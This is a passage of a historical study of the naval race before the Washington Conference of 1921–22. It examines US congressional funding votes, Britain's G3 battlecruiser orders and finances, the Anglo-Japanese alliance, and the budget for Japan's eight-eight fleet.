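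The calculation assumes that the finished ship is still worth having, which was not true of every half-built battleship in 1921. France had started five *Normandie*-class battleships before the war and then abandoned them. *The Engineer*, a British journal which Underwood reprinted, estimated that completing them would cost £28 million and still leave them inferior to the capital ships under construction elsewhere. In June 1921 the French government decided to scrap four and turn the fifth into an aircraft carrier, with no foreign concession in return. The American ships were newer designs, and a finished *South Dakota* would have been among the strongest battleships in the world, so the United States had more reason to finish its ships.

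Politicians also dislike scrapping something that looks nearly ready, whatever the figures. Seven shipyards on both coasts, four of them owned by the navy, were building the fifteen ships, and each further month of work would have made the loss more visible. Maurer argues that after another year the political will to scrap the ships might have gone, and points to Japan's refusal to give up the nearly finished *Mutsu*. In November 1921 the hardest American ship to give up was the *Maryland*, which was already in service. Hughes left it out of his offer but included the *Washington*, launched ten weeks earlier.

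## Whether Congress would have paid to finish the program

Congress would probably never have paid for the whole program. When Hughes made his offer in November 1921, it had voted money for the ships only until the following June. Finishing them would have taken several more annual appropriations, and the same Congress had just called almost unanimously for a disarmament conference. But it had also refused every amendment that would have held back the building money, so a foreign government could not count on the ships being cancelled.

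### Borah's resolution

Senator William Borah, an Idaho Republican, had fought to keep the United States out of the League of Nations. In late 1920 the League invited President Wilson to send a delegation to its commission on armaments. Wilson refused because the United States was not a member, and Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana proposed sending delegates anyway. Borah wanted disarmament without the League. On 14 December he introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to a separate conference, where the three countries would agree to halve their naval building for five years. That would have slowed the 1916 program without requiring any of them to scrap ships.

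Josephus Daniels, still secretary of the navy, was arguing the opposite to a House committee. *Practical Disarmament* (1920), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported that he called a five-year check on construction a "blunder worse than a crime" and wanted $600 million for the navy. The editorial predicted that Congress would side with Borah unless Daniels could explain why the country needed such a fleet in peacetime.

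In January 1921 the Senate passed another Borah resolution, seeking a six-month suspension of building while experts considered whether aircraft and submarines had made the battleship obsolete. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy secretary, replied on 2 February that the battleship would remain the backbone of the fleet until aircraft had proved themselves. The Senate could not stop the work by itself, and construction continued.

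### The votes of 1921

The argument then moved to the naval appropriation for fiscal year 1922 (July 1921 to June 1922). The July vote counts below come from official roll-call records, and the others come from press reports.

| Date in 1921 | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | House | Withhold money for the 1916 program until Harding calls a conference | Defeated |
| 28 April | House | Withhold the money, as in February | Defeated "by a large majority" |
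| 28 April | House | Pass the naval bill | 217–15 |
| 24 May | Senate | Keep 120,000 men in the navy | 45–23 |
| 25 May | Senate | Ask Harding to call a conference | 74–0 |
| End of June | House | Accept the Senate's request for a conference | 330–4 |
| 6 July | Senate | Accept the compromise naval bill | 43–7 |

Representative Brooks of Illinois proposed the February amendment three weeks before Harding took office. *Naval Armaments* (Otago Daily Times, 1921) reported that the House rejected it and passed a bill that funded the 1916 program but cut the number of enlisted men. The bill had not become law when that Congress ended in March, so the new House had to start again.

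In April the House again refused to make the money conditional. Frank Mondell, the Republican leader, indicated that he was speaking for Harding and said Congress should take no step toward disarmament until it was certain that other countries would not misunderstand American motives. The Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921) adds that the administration thought disarmament might fail unless handled with extreme care. Some members may therefore have voted for the ships to protect the coming negotiations. Only 232 of the 435 members took part in the final vote, so the result is better evidence of weak opposition than of strong support.

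The bill had a harder time in the Senate. On 4 May the naval committee followed Harding's wishes and rejected Borah's conference proposal, according to JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021), a history blog's summary of the day's news. Borah and William King, a Democrat from Utah, then attacked the naval bill on the floor. By 16 May the Senate had not voted on a single provision; the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Vote Blocked* (1921) reports Borah's complaint that the American navy needed 20,000 more men than the British, who had a worldwide empire to defend.

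The big-navy senators won a test vote on 24 May. JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021), which draws on the New York Tribune, puts the Senate's version of the bill at nearly $500 million, about $100 million more than the House had voted. The test vote was the closest of the year, but it was about the number of sailors, and a senator could want fewer sailors and still want the battleships finished.

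Borah won his conference vote the next day because the administration had stopped resisting. The dispatch *Senate Approval for Disarmament* (1921) explains that the administration's supporters had agreed the week before to back him. His amendment asked for yearly reductions over five years and left their size to the three governments, so Borah had dropped his demand for a cut of half. The Taranaki Daily News's *Disarmament* (1921) wrongly described the amendment as a request for a five-year building holiday. The amendment put no condition on the building money, so even a senator who wanted every ship completed could support it.

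House leaders, however, promised "unyielding opposition" to Borah's amendment, according to JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021). After conferring with Harding, Mondell confirmed that the president opposed it, although the administration's supporters in the Senate had just voted for it. The Senate meanwhile defeated two other disarmament amendments to the bill. In June the Republicans on the House foreign affairs committee offered a substitute that endorsed Harding's declared plan to call a conference. Harding then told Mondell that he cared more about a favourable attitude in Congress than about the wording, and the House accepted Borah's version. By then both sides wanted a conference and disagreed mainly over whether Congress or the president should take the lead.

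The naval bill still wasn't law. The Senate accepted a compromise on 6 July, according to *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* in Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Two days later the House voted 252 to 54 against a Senate amendment on contracts with government-owned establishments, as Voteview's *67th Congress > House > Vote 60* shows. The bill became law on 12 July, twelve days into the financial year.

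The votes of 74 to 0 and 330 to 4 showed support for a conference, not opposition to the ships. When members had to choose whether to withhold the building money, they voted to spend it, but only for one year at a time.

### What a year's money could buy

The House bill of April came to $396 million, which had to cover pay, fuel, repairs and the navy's other expenses as well as construction.

Senator Irvine Lenroot of Wisconsin said that the Senate's extra 20,000 men would cost $25 million to $30 million, or $1,250 to $1,500 each. At that rate, the 100,000 men in the House bill would have cost roughly $125 million to $150 million, leaving only about $250 million to $270 million for everything else.

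Finishing the fifteen capital ships would have cost at most about $660 million, and probably a good deal less. If the cost was at least half that, finishing them in three years would have taken $110 million to $220 million a year. The lower figure is more than two-fifths of what the House bill left after personnel costs, and the higher is more than four-fifths. The navy also had light cruisers and submarines to finish and a fleet to run, so a three-year schedule would probably have needed larger bills than the one the House passed.

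Congress had once been willing to spend on that scale. The 1916 act passed the Senate 71 to 8 and the House 283 to 51, and it provided $139 million for new ships in its first year, when prices were lower. After the war, Congress cut the program's annual funding just as the navy wanted money to start the *South Dakotas* and the battlecruisers. The General Board warned in 1919 and 1920 that the work was falling behind.

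By September 1921 the Board expected the program to be complete by 1928, whereas a year earlier the Navy Department had forecast 1923. Spread over six years, the remaining work would have cost perhaps $55 million to $110 million a year, which Congress could have funded much more easily.

But a slower schedule also gave Congress more chances to stop paying. Suppose Congress had a 90 percent chance of approving the money each year. The program would then have a 73 percent chance of surviving three annual votes and a 53 percent chance of surviving six. If the yearly chance was only 80 percent, these figures would fall to 51 and 26 percent. In the earlier example, country B stood to lose 50 if country A finished its ships. With a yearly chance of 90 percent, the most B would concede would fall from about 36 with three votes to about 27 with six.

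In practice, each vote would have been influenced by earlier ones. Congress might have found it harder to abandon a ship after each further payment, or it might have grown more tired of paying. It could also have stopped partway, leaving the United States with some of the ships, which a rival would have had to take into account.

### What American officials expected

Harding had told Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, that he wanted the battlecruisers. The two men's support would have helped, but neither could guarantee a majority for funding them several years in a row. Hughes's willingness to trade the ships is poor evidence of what he expected from Congress, because he had good reason to offer them whether he thought Congress would abandon them or thought it would finish them and Britain and Japan would build in response.

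Even the navy's supporters in Congress were looking for savings. On 29 June Thomas Butler, the chairman of the House naval committee, asked the House to halve a $50,000 allowance for compiling the service records of men who had served in the war. "I believe they have been loafing on this work," he said of the officials responsible (Congressional Record, 1921). This doesn't show that he would have abandoned a battleship, but the navy could expect close questions about much larger sums.

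Opponents of the program also gained a new argument soon after the bill became law. In July 1921 American bombers sank the *Ostfriesland*, a captured German dreadnought, in tests. Naval officers objected that the ship was old, stationary and undefended, and that its watertight compartments were in poor condition. Their objections had merit, but Congress would have considered the next appropriation knowing that aircraft had sunk a battleship.

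Admiral William Pratt, a naval adviser to the American delegation, wrote after the conference that Congress would probably not have voted the money to complete the ships. He was hardly neutral, since he was defending a treaty that he had worked on and that most senior officers disliked. But he was also admitting that his own service could not have got what it wanted, and he had little professional reason to exaggerate that.

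Congress's later actions support him. From 1922 until early 1929 it voted money for major new naval construction only once, in 1924, and it would not build the fleet up to the treaty limits. It had been reluctant in peacetime before, too. The navy had reached three new battleships a year under Theodore Roosevelt, but by 1912 Congress would authorize only one.

Neither comparison is exact. The treaty itself made naval spending seem less urgent in the 1920s, and without it American voters would have seen Britain and Japan building. Refusing to start a ship is also easier than abandoning one that is a quarter finished. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that Congress was unlikely to pay for all fifteen ships. It would probably have funded the *Colorado*, the *West Virginia* and the *Washington*, which needed relatively little more money. The *South Dakotas* and the *Lexingtons* would have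 been the obvious ships to cut, and they were the ones that most worried the British.

### What London and Tokyo could see

Foreign governments could follow all of this in the press. News agencies cabled the votes abroad within a day or two, and New Zealand newspapers printed them. The Otago newspaper's report on the February vote carried the headlines "America's bid for supremacy" and "British navy to be eclipsed". In May the New Zealand Herald reported that Borah and King had blocked the bill. The British Admiralty was almost certainly at least as well informed as these newspapers' readers.

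British naval leaders nevertheless expected the Americans to go on building. Beatty predicted in the month of Borah's first resolution that Harding's administration would finish the ships already laid down, and the Admiralty made its forecast for the American battlecruisers the following February. Both judgments came before most of the 1921 votes, and the Admiralty had an interest in taking the threat seriously because it wanted ships of its own. But the votes gave it little reason to change its mind about the coming year, since the House had twice refused to hold back the money and the Senate's long delay had ended in a bill that kept the work going.

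Funding for later years was much more uncertain and depended on how the conference ended. Many members of Congress who voted for the building money also wanted an agreement. If the talks had failed and Americans had blamed Britain or Japan, some of them might have become more willing to finish the ships. The Admiralty had feared a similar reaction to British pressure in 1919. In November 1921, a British minister therefore had to guess what Congress would do if the conference failed, and could not reliably judge this from Congress's enthusiasm for holding it. This uncertainty gave the American threat more force than Congress's general weariness with naval spending would suggest.

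There is less evidence about Tokyo. In October 1921 the General Board argued that the fifteen ships had persuaded Japan to attend the conference and to seek a settlement over China and the Pacific island of Yap. The Board was guessing at Japanese motives, and it was resisting a plan to scrap those ships at the time. According to The Harvard Crimson, Britain and Japan had both signalled by December 1920 that they would work toward disarmament if the United States did the same. The appropriation votes of 1921 came too late to explain that first interest, though they could have affected how much each government was willing to concede.

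## Britain's battlecruiser orders and its strained finances

Britain could probably have paid for the four battlecruisers it ordered in October 1921, and most of the evidence suggests that the Cabinet was ready to build them. But ministers could not see how to pay for a naval race that might go on for years afterwards. They badly wanted an agreement with the United States, but they would not stop building without one.

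### From supremacy to equality

Before the First World War, Britain followed a two-power standard, which required its battle fleet to match the next two largest combined. British governments left the United States out of the calculation because it was far from Europe. After 1918, the American navy was the one most likely to overtake Britain's.

Ministers at first tried to keep ignoring the American fleet. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed services to assume that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years. Gamble reports that it also capped naval spending at £60 million a year and ruled out new warships. Lloyd George wanted the Admiralty to leave the American fleet out of its comparisons. The Admiralty replied in October that without new ships Britain would rank only second among naval powers by the end of 1923.

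In March 1920 Walter Long announced to the House of Commons that Britain would keep a navy at least equal to any other, a promise that became known as the one-power standard. Britain still had far more ships than any other country, so at first the standard cost nothing, and Long asked for no new capital ships that year. But the standard made British naval spending depend on decisions in Washington. If Congress kept paying for the 1916 program, Britain would have to build too or abandon the standard.

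By October 1921 the Admiralty doubted that it could even match the American navy. It would have liked a margin over the Americans, but wrote that "we shall be put hard to it to obtain absolute equality".

### The decision to build again

In July 1920 Beatty asked for four capital ships in 1921 and four more in 1922. With some smaller vessels and aircraft carrier work, the program would cost £84.5 million. The Cabinet declined to commit itself. The Admiralty tried again on 22 November, with a forecast of the three fleets in 1924–25.

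| Capital ships in 1924–25 | Britain, no new ships | Britain, eight new ships | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Jutland, over 40,000 tons | 1 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Others of at least 30,000 tons, with guns of 14 inches or more | 13 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| At least 25,000 tons, with smaller guns | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The one British ship in the top row was the *Hood*, and the twelve American ships were the *South Dakotas* and the *Lexingtons*. The *Morning Post*'s higher figure for American ships included smaller post-Jutland ships, which the Admiralty put in its second group.

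Both forecasts assumed that the Americans would finish on time. The Admiralty's was also optimistic about British construction. Its costing spread payments for the last four British ships into 1925–26, so Britain could hardly have had all nine a year earlier. The Admiralty admitted that even if work began promptly, Britain would fall below the one-power standard for a time between 1923 and 1925.

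Lloyd George looked for a way to postpone an answer. Retired officers were arguing in the newspapers that submarines and aircraft had made the battleship obsolete, and on 8 December he persuaded the Cabinet to put off new construction until an inquiry had examined the question.

The Committee of Imperial Defence met six days later. Lloyd George asked its members to name the probable enemy. No European country had a formidable fleet, he said, which left the United States and Japan, and both were friendly. He insisted that Britain could not fight the United States, because Canada's border was indefensible and a shipbuilding competition "might be ruinous". Churchill, then secretary of state for war and air, argued that Britain must remain the strongest naval power, but he wanted to measure strength by whole fleets, not by post-Jutland ships alone.

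Beatty said that Britain could accept nine post-Jutland ships to the Americans' twelve, because its designs were better and it had a better proportion of other warships. He also warned that Britain was losing the ability to make armour. One works near Manchester had closed, and the armaments firm Vickers had contracted to supply 7,600 tons of armour plate to Japan.

Austen Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, wanted to avoid a building race with America. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, pointed out that the Americans were having trouble crewing the ships they already had. He feared that British building would provoke them, and preferred to accept some risk and look for a diplomatic solution. The committee approved no ships. It agreed that the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, would consult Sir Auckland Geddes, the ambassador in Washington, about the prospects for limiting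 armaments.

In Gamble's account of the meeting, nobody proposed waiting for Congress to lose interest. Some British officials did have doubts about the American program. Goldstein quotes Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office, who thought early in 1921 that it would remain a paper fleet unless the Midwest came to support a big navy. He also expected Harding to face pressure to save money. His view had little effect on the Cabinet's decisions that year.

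The battleship inquiry split evenly in March. Bonar Law and two other ministers found no adequate evidence that the battleship was obsolete, but doubted that this was the time to build "big and costly vessels". Beatty, Churchill and Long wanted to start new ships immediately. That month, according to Goldstein, the Cabinet reluctantly authorized money to begin four battlecruisers.

Maurer dates Britain's decision to compete to that winter. He argues that ministers still hoped for an agreement but meant to keep pace with American and Japanese construction if they could not get one. The commitment was looser than this suggests, because the Cabinet did not authorize the Admiralty to build until 20 July. It then agreed that Britain needed the four ships to meet those under construction in the United States and Japan. The chancellor warned of the heavy cost, but his colleagues went ahead.

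### The G3 design

These four battlecruisers, of the G3 design, were to carry 16-inch guns and displace about 48,000 tons each, nearly 7,000 more than the *Hood*. Hughes would call them the "new Hoods" in his proposal, although their design was new.

British designers had studied Jutland and the *Baden*, a modern German battleship that Britain had acquired after the war. They sloped the armour, concentrated it over the most important parts of the ship, and set it higher to protect better against bombs and steeply falling shells. A layer of water between the outer hull and the inner bulkheads would help absorb a torpedo's explosion.

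A G3 would have been heavier than any American ship under construction and much better protected than a *Lexington*. Gamble considers the design a "quantum leap" beyond the ships of the 1916 program, which he says the Americans designed before Jutland. That is misleading about the *Lexingtons*, whose designers thickened their armour after the battle.

The Admiralty put the cost of the four ships at £37.5 million, or about £9.4 million each. It expected to spend £9 million in the financial year 1921–22, £15.5 million in the next and £13 million in the year after that. Four battleships with 18-inch guns would follow for another £37.5 million. There would be other costs too, because none of the royal dockyards could take a ship more than 100 feet wide, and the torpedo protection made the new ships wider than that.

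The dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire, would not promise regular contributions to the navy, but at a conference in London on 20 July their prime ministers agreed to put a share of German reparations towards the new ships. The sum they divided up was a little over £16 million, less than half the price of the four battlecruisers, and most of it was Britain's own share.

### Ships to build and ships to trade

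Beatty had asked for the G3s a year before the Cabinet approved them, when no disarmament conference was in sight, and the Cabinet gave a military reason for its approval. This suggests that ministers did not want the ships only as bargaining chips, although they had known for ten days that Harding was inviting Britain to a conference. The Admiralty placed the orders in October.

Ministers had another set of ships in mind for bargaining. On 21 October Churchill suggested to a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence that Britain adopt a "paper programme" of capital ships and offer to give it up. He said the tactic had worked against Germany before the war. According to Gamble, the obvious candidates were the four battleships with 18-inch guns, which the Cabinet had not authorized. On 1 November the Cabinet gave Balfour discretion to use such a program "for bargaining" at Washington.

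The paper battleships were a bluff in the sense defined earlier, since nobody had decided to build them. If ministers had seen the G3s mainly as bargaining chips, they would have had less reason to invent more, though they may just have wanted more to trade. The bluff was unlikely to work. Hughes opened the conference by proposing to end all capital ship programs, "either actual or projected", so Britain could not expect much in return for ships it had only talked about.

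The Admiralty suspended work on the G3s within a week of Hughes's speech. The Hokitika Guardian's *Navy Building Stops* (1921), a cabled report from London, describes consternation on the Clyde, where shipyards had expected three of the ships to bring three years' work and £15 million. The Beardmore company ordered the closure of its Parkhead steelworks, which employed three thousand men and had relit its furnaces a few days before.

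In theory, suspending the ships did little to weaken Britain's bargaining position. The shipyards had not yet laid any keels, and the Admiralty's order was said to involve no delay if the Washington plan fell through. But critics in the shipbuilding industry argued that if the conference failed and the government had to rush the work in the spring, the effect abroad would be the opposite of the one intended. Commander Carlyon Bellairs, a naval commentator, thought the suspension mattered more as proof of British good faith than for the money it saved. The Americans made no such gesture, and launched the battleship *West Virginia* as the British work stopped.

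The Cabinet also wanted the battlecruisers for reasons other than fighting. The Taranaki Daily News's *Effect on Industry* (1921) reported that Hughes's plan would hurt twelve large British firms, which together normally employed nearly 100,000 people. The admirals feared that a ten-year holiday would destroy the firms' ability to make guns and armour. Lloyd George was prepared to risk that, and on 15 November he told Balfour that he would rather use subsidies to keep the plants open than spoil the holiday by building new battleships.

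The most likely explanation is that the Cabinet ordered the G3s because it expected to need them if there was no agreement, but hoped that an agreement would make them unnecessary. This made them good bargaining chips, because Britain had a real reason to finish them but had spent so little that it could stop cheaply. The treaty allowed Britain two smaller battleships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, and the Admiralty cancelled the G3s.

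### What Britain could afford

The war had badly damaged Britain's public finances. The national debt rose from about £650 million before the war to a peak of £7,830 million in March 1920, according to estimates Gamble collects. Interest and other debt charges, which had taken about 14 percent of the pre-war budget, now took two-fifths of tax revenue. The standard rate of income tax rose from under 6 percent in 1913–14 to 30 percent by 1918–19, and the number of people paying it rose from 1.2 million to 7.8 million.

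Britain had borrowed about £1,027 million from the United States during the war. It had lent even more to its allies, but a third of that had gone to Russia, whose Bolshevik government refused to repay it.

Britain's debt to the United States gave Washington leverage unrelated to warships. Curzon warned Churchill that the Americans could always tell Britain to stop building and drop its alliance with Japan, or else start paying the interest and arrears it owed. Auckland Geddes thought that Harding's incoming administration wanted to treat Britain "as a vassal State so long as the debt remains unpaid". This makes it harder to say how much of Britain's willingness to negotiate came from American shipbuilding.

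In 1921 the government put Sir Eric Geddes, the ambassador's brother, in charge of a committee of businessmen to find about £100 million of cuts. He had run the Admiralty during the war and was one of the ministers who had sided with Bonar Law in the battleship inquiry. In October the committee complained that the navy's budget for 1922–23 would be £81.18 million, only £1.3 million less than the year before. Falling prices had saved more than £11 million, but the new capital ships had used up nearly £10 million of that saving. The committee suggested delaying the ships until after the conference, and asked how risky it would be to start only two of them.

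The Geddes Committee delivered its first report in December 1921, while the delegates were in Washington, and recommended cutting about £21 million from the naval budget. Its last report followed in February 1922, after they had signed the treaty. The Admiralty had suspended the G3s in November, before the first report, so the reports cannot have caused the suspension, but the questions asked in October show that the ships were already a target.

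Britain could still have afforded the ships if the government had wanted them enough. Spending on all eight would have peaked at £20.5 million in 1923–24. That was about a quarter of the naval budget, but less than 2 percent of the roughly £1,100 million a year that the government was spending when the Admiralty proposed them.

The eight ships would still have left Britain with nine post-Jutland ships against twelve American ones, and either rival might have responded with more. Maurer notes that even by the Admiralty's projections, the United States could stay ahead in an all-out competition. Chamberlain had warned in November 1920 that once Britain entered a race with America, any hope of cutting the naval budget would disappear indefinitely. By October 1921 the Committee of Imperial Defence had accepted the Treasury's view that, without an immediate cut in military spending, the government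 could balance its budget only by raising taxes, which ministers thought politically unacceptable.

Gamble offers a different explanation, that the Cabinet had lost faith in the battleship. Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, wrote in his diary in December 1920 that Lloyd George wanted "to be able to prove that the Capital Ship is doomed". If the prime minister believed this, he was giving up ships he thought a poor use of money. Yet his Cabinet approved four of these ships seven months after the diary entry. Ministers were evidently less troubled by doubts about the battleship than by the prospect that the United States and Japan would have new ones and Britain would not.

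Britain's finances made it want a deal, but in the summer of 1921 it was still prepared to build without one. This does not fit the idea that all three countries were about to stop anyway. How long Britain would have continued is less clear, since the first four ships had Cabinet approval and a place in the budget, but the second four had neither.

The American program also appears to have influenced the British government. Britain was ordering ships largely because of it. Goldstein reports that when ministers tried that summer to arrange preliminary talks with the United States, they mainly wanted the Americans "to abandon [their] intention to build a great Navy". Churchill thought the United States had "a great deal to give and a great deal more to withhold".

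### The alliance with Japan

The United States also wanted Britain to end its alliance with Japan. The two countries had signed it in 1902, when both were worried about Russia, and had renewed it in 1905 and 1911. It had allowed Britain to bring ships home from the Pacific to face Germany. By 1921 Germany had almost no fleet and Russia was weak, so Americans suspected that the alliance was now aimed at them.

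Britain's treaty with Japan did not oblige it to fight the United States. Since 1911 the treaty had exempted each ally from going to war with any country with which it had an arbitration treaty, and Britain had told Japan that its 1914 peace commission treaty with the Americans counted as one. This did not reassure Hughes, who told the British informally that he viewed renewal in any form "with disquietude".

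The alliance was a cheap substitute for a British Pacific fleet. The Admiralty planned to keep most of its capital ships in European waters and had no base in the Far East that could support the newest ones. Officials estimated that developing Singapore would cost £4.9 million over eight years. The Committee of Imperial Defence favoured renewing the alliance, partly to put off such expenses.

The Empire was divided over the alliance with Japan. Australia and New Zealand wanted to renew it because they feared Japan, while Arthur Meighen, the Canadian prime minister, opposed renewal in any form because he feared a quarrel with the United States. At the end of June 1921 the lord chancellor, the government's senior law officer, ruled that the alliance would continue until one side gave notice, which gave the government more time to decide. Curzon then asked the American ambassador to propose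 that Harding call a conference, adding that the agreement Britain hoped for would end the alliance.

From Washington on 11 November, the day before the conference opened, Balfour told Lloyd George that the alliance was "first and foremost" among the obstacles to limiting armaments. He showed Hughes a draft agreement to replace it with an arrangement among Britain, Japan and the United States. Hughes listened politely but offered nothing in return. Goldstein observes that Hughes had no reason to offer anything, since Britain was already giving way on key issues.

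Ending the alliance was therefore one of the concessions Britain made to get naval limits, but American shipbuilding was only one reason for it. Canada's opposition and the war debt would have put pressure on the alliance even if the Americans had not been building battleships. Britain also gave up more than it had intended. Balfour's draft would have allowed Britain and Japan to make a new defensive alliance if Germany or Russia threatened them again. The Four-Power Treaty, signed in December, left this out and committed the governments only to consulting one another.

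## Japan's eight-eight program and its cost

Japan was still paying for the eight-eight program when the conference opened, although its navy minister had admitted in 1919 that the country could not outbuild the United States. A slump in 1920 made it unlikely that Japan would finish all sixteen ships on time, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, kept funding the program, and six of the ships were complete or under construction. Cutting the program alone would have saved Japan money while the Americans went on building, whereas a treaty could halt construction in both countries.

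### From the 1907 policy to the 1920 vote

The program began with the Imperial National Defence Policy of 1907, two years after Japan's victory over Russia. The policy called for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, a type that battlecruisers soon replaced. Sadao Asada (1994), in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, traces to the same year the doctrines that Japan needed a fleet 70 percent as strong as the American one and that the United States was the navy's "hypothetical enemy". Japanese admirals planned against the strongest force that might confront Japan, friendly or not, which let them ask for more money. They did not expect war with the United States in 1907, and Asada calls the country a "budgetary enemy" in that period.

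For years the navy got its ships in small batches. In 1910 the naval staff asked for all sixteen, and the Diet eventually authorized one battleship and four battlecruisers. Three more battleships followed in 1913. The Diet refused another four in 1915 but approved a battleship and two battlecruisers in 1916, then three battleships in 1917 in response to the American program. In 1918 the cabinet approved two more battlecruisers.

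On paper, the program now had eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. By then, however, the newest designs so outclassed the earlier ships that the navy restarted its count with the *Nagato*, a battleship with 16-inch guns, and excluded the eight capital ships approved before it. In 1920 the government of Hara Takashi persuaded a reluctant Diet to pay for eight more, all due by 1927.

The navy wanted every first-line ship to be no more than eight years old. To keep sixteen ships under that limit, Japan would have had to complete an average of two a year indefinitely, so the heavy spending would have continued after 1927.

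Relations with the United States had worsened as Japan expanded in China and Siberia and hostility to Japanese immigrants revived in California. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, told the cabinet in July 1917 that America was the first hypothetical enemy in naval armaments. In public he called it preposterous to suggest that Japan was building to compete with the Americans, and said that the planned fleet could perhaps be reduced.

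### The sixteen ships in November 1921

| Ships | Type | Approved | State when the conference opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nagato* | Battleship | 1916 | In service |
| *Mutsu* | Battleship | 1917 | Finished, according to Japan |
| *Kaga*, *Tosa* | Battleships | 1917 | Under construction, due in 1922 |
| *Amagi*, *Akagi* | Battlecruisers | 1916 | Under construction |
| *Atago*, *Takao* | Battlecruisers | 1918 | Some material assembled, keels not laid |
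| Four *Kii*-class ships | Fast battleships | 1920 | Planned |
| Four ships with 18-inch guns | Fast battleships | 1920 | Planned |

Japan had not yet laid keels for ten of its sixteen ships, whereas American builders had started every ship in their program. But the *Kaga* and the *Tosa* were due well before any *South Dakota*-class battleship could be ready, and either would have been a match for the best American battleship then at sea.

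### Why the navy wanted 70 percent

Japanese planners expected that in a war with the United States, the American fleet would cross the Pacific. They planned to capture the American naval base on Luzon, in the Philippines, at the start of the war, then intercept the fleet in the western Pacific and destroy it in one decisive battle. They assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defending fleet to win.

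If the Americans brought ten ships of equal quality, their margin over seven Japanese ships would be 43 percent, which was too small. Their margin over six would be 67 percent, which was more than enough. Japan's break-even point was two-thirds of American strength, or about 6.7 ships, so a 70 percent ratio was slightly above it and a 60 percent ratio clearly below. Japanese officers described 70 percent as insufficient for attack and adequate for defence.

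American planners made much the same calculation. In October 1920 Japan obtained a copy of a confidential American plan for a Pacific offensive. From this and other intelligence, the Japanese naval staff concluded that the Americans also wanted an advantage of at least three to two. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert and no relation of the minister, later said that this was why the Americans insisted on 60 percent for Japan and the Japanese on 70. No ratio could make both navies feel safe, because if Japan's fleet was strong enough to stop an American offensive, the Americans could not count on beating it.

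The 70 percent rule was imprecise. For an American fleet of eighteen capital ships, the difference between 60 and 70 percent is fewer than two Japanese ships. The rule also depended on geography. An attacking American fleet needed a large margin because it would be fighting thousands of miles from its main repair yards. With well-defended bases in Guam and the Philippines, it could have managed with a smaller one. Katō Tomosaburō thought these bases mattered more than the exact ratio, and at Washington he accepted 60 percent in return for a freeze on fortifying them.

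The eight-eight program called for a fixed number of ships, whereas the goal of a 70 percent ratio depended on what the Americans built. The British Admiralty forecast that in 1924–25 Japan would have 67 percent as many of the largest post-Jutland ships as the United States, but only 52 percent as many if the next group of modern ships was included. By 1927 Japan was supposed to have sixteen new ships, as many as in the whole American program of 1916, but this would match the American number only if the United States started no others in the meantime.

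### How much of the budget went to the navy

Newspapers often reported that Japan was spending half its budget on armaments. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) carried a cable from Tokyo saying that the Diet had passed a budget giving half the national revenue to the armed services. The Christchurch Star's *Japan's Budget* (1921) had earlier reported the same share but put the total budget at only 562 million yen. The actual budget was almost three times as large, so the Christchurch paper's cable had probably dropped the first digit of 1,562 million.

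The economist Ogawa Gōtarō (1921), in *大正十年度の豫算を讀む* ("Reading the Budget for Fiscal 1921"), put the general account, the main government budget, at ¥1,584 million for the year from April 1921. The army and navy received 48 percent of it, or ¥765 million, which was slightly more than the government expected to collect in taxes.

Ogawa thought the comparison was misleading. Japan had 36 special accounts outside the general one, covering the state railways, the colonies, government factories and other activities. After adding these and removing transfers between accounts, he put total spending at about ¥3 billion, of which the armed services took only about a quarter. He put the figure for the large Western powers at under a fifth, though they were paying much more interest on war debts.

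Both of Ogawa's percentages are correct, but the first is more useful for judging whether Japan could afford its battleships. Warships competed with schools and roads for money in the general account, while fares largely paid for the railways.

Neither figure separates the navy from the army. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget 1922-1923 reduced* (2022), a naval history blog post summarizing a note from the Dutch embassy in Tokyo, lists ¥499 million for the navy and ¥273 million for the army in 1921–22, with ¥394 million and ¥253 million planned for the following year. The last row below comes from a British parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1925).

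| Financial year | Share of spending | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 48% | Army and navy, general account | Ogawa |
| 1921–22 | About 25% | Army and navy, general and special accounts | Ogawa |
| 1921–22 | About 31% | Navy only, general account | warshipsresearch for the navy, Ogawa for the total |
| 1922–23 | 44% | Army and navy, planned budget | warshipsresearch |
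| 1922–23 | About 27% | Navy only, planned budget | warshipsresearch |
| 1924–25 | About 15% | Navy only, "national expenditure" | Hansard |

Japan's military spending had long been high. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance Japan* says that the armed services took more than a quarter of government spending in every year from 1894 to 1945, though it notes that definitions vary. By 1921 the budget itself had become much larger. According to *ワシントン軍縮体制及び関東大震災の財務処理* and other chapters of the Ministry of Finance's official history, the general account grew from less than ¥600 million before the war to more than ¥1 billion by 1918. In 1921–22 the navy was due to spend more than four-fifths as much as the entire prewar general account.

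### The price of the ships

The *Directory and Chronicle 1921*, a commercial handbook for East Asia, reported that the 1920–21 budget set aside ¥863 million for extraordinary naval spending over the years to 1927, or about ¥108 million a year. Extraordinary spending meant new ships and other special projects, while the ordinary budget covered running costs. The handbook put total naval spending under the plan at only ¥160 million a year, less than a third of the navy's actual budget for 1921–22, so this figure must have left out a great deal.

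Koike Seiichi's *ワシントン海軍軍縮会議前後の海軍部内状況*, a study of the navy's internal politics around the time of the conference, is a better guide to the yearly cost of the capital ships. Its tables, drawn from the navy ministry's yearbook, show that the 1922–23 budget allotted ¥102 million to capital ships, about a quarter of the naval budget and 7 percent of the general account. That 7 percent was more than three times the share of British spending that the Admiralty's eight new ships would have taken at their peak.

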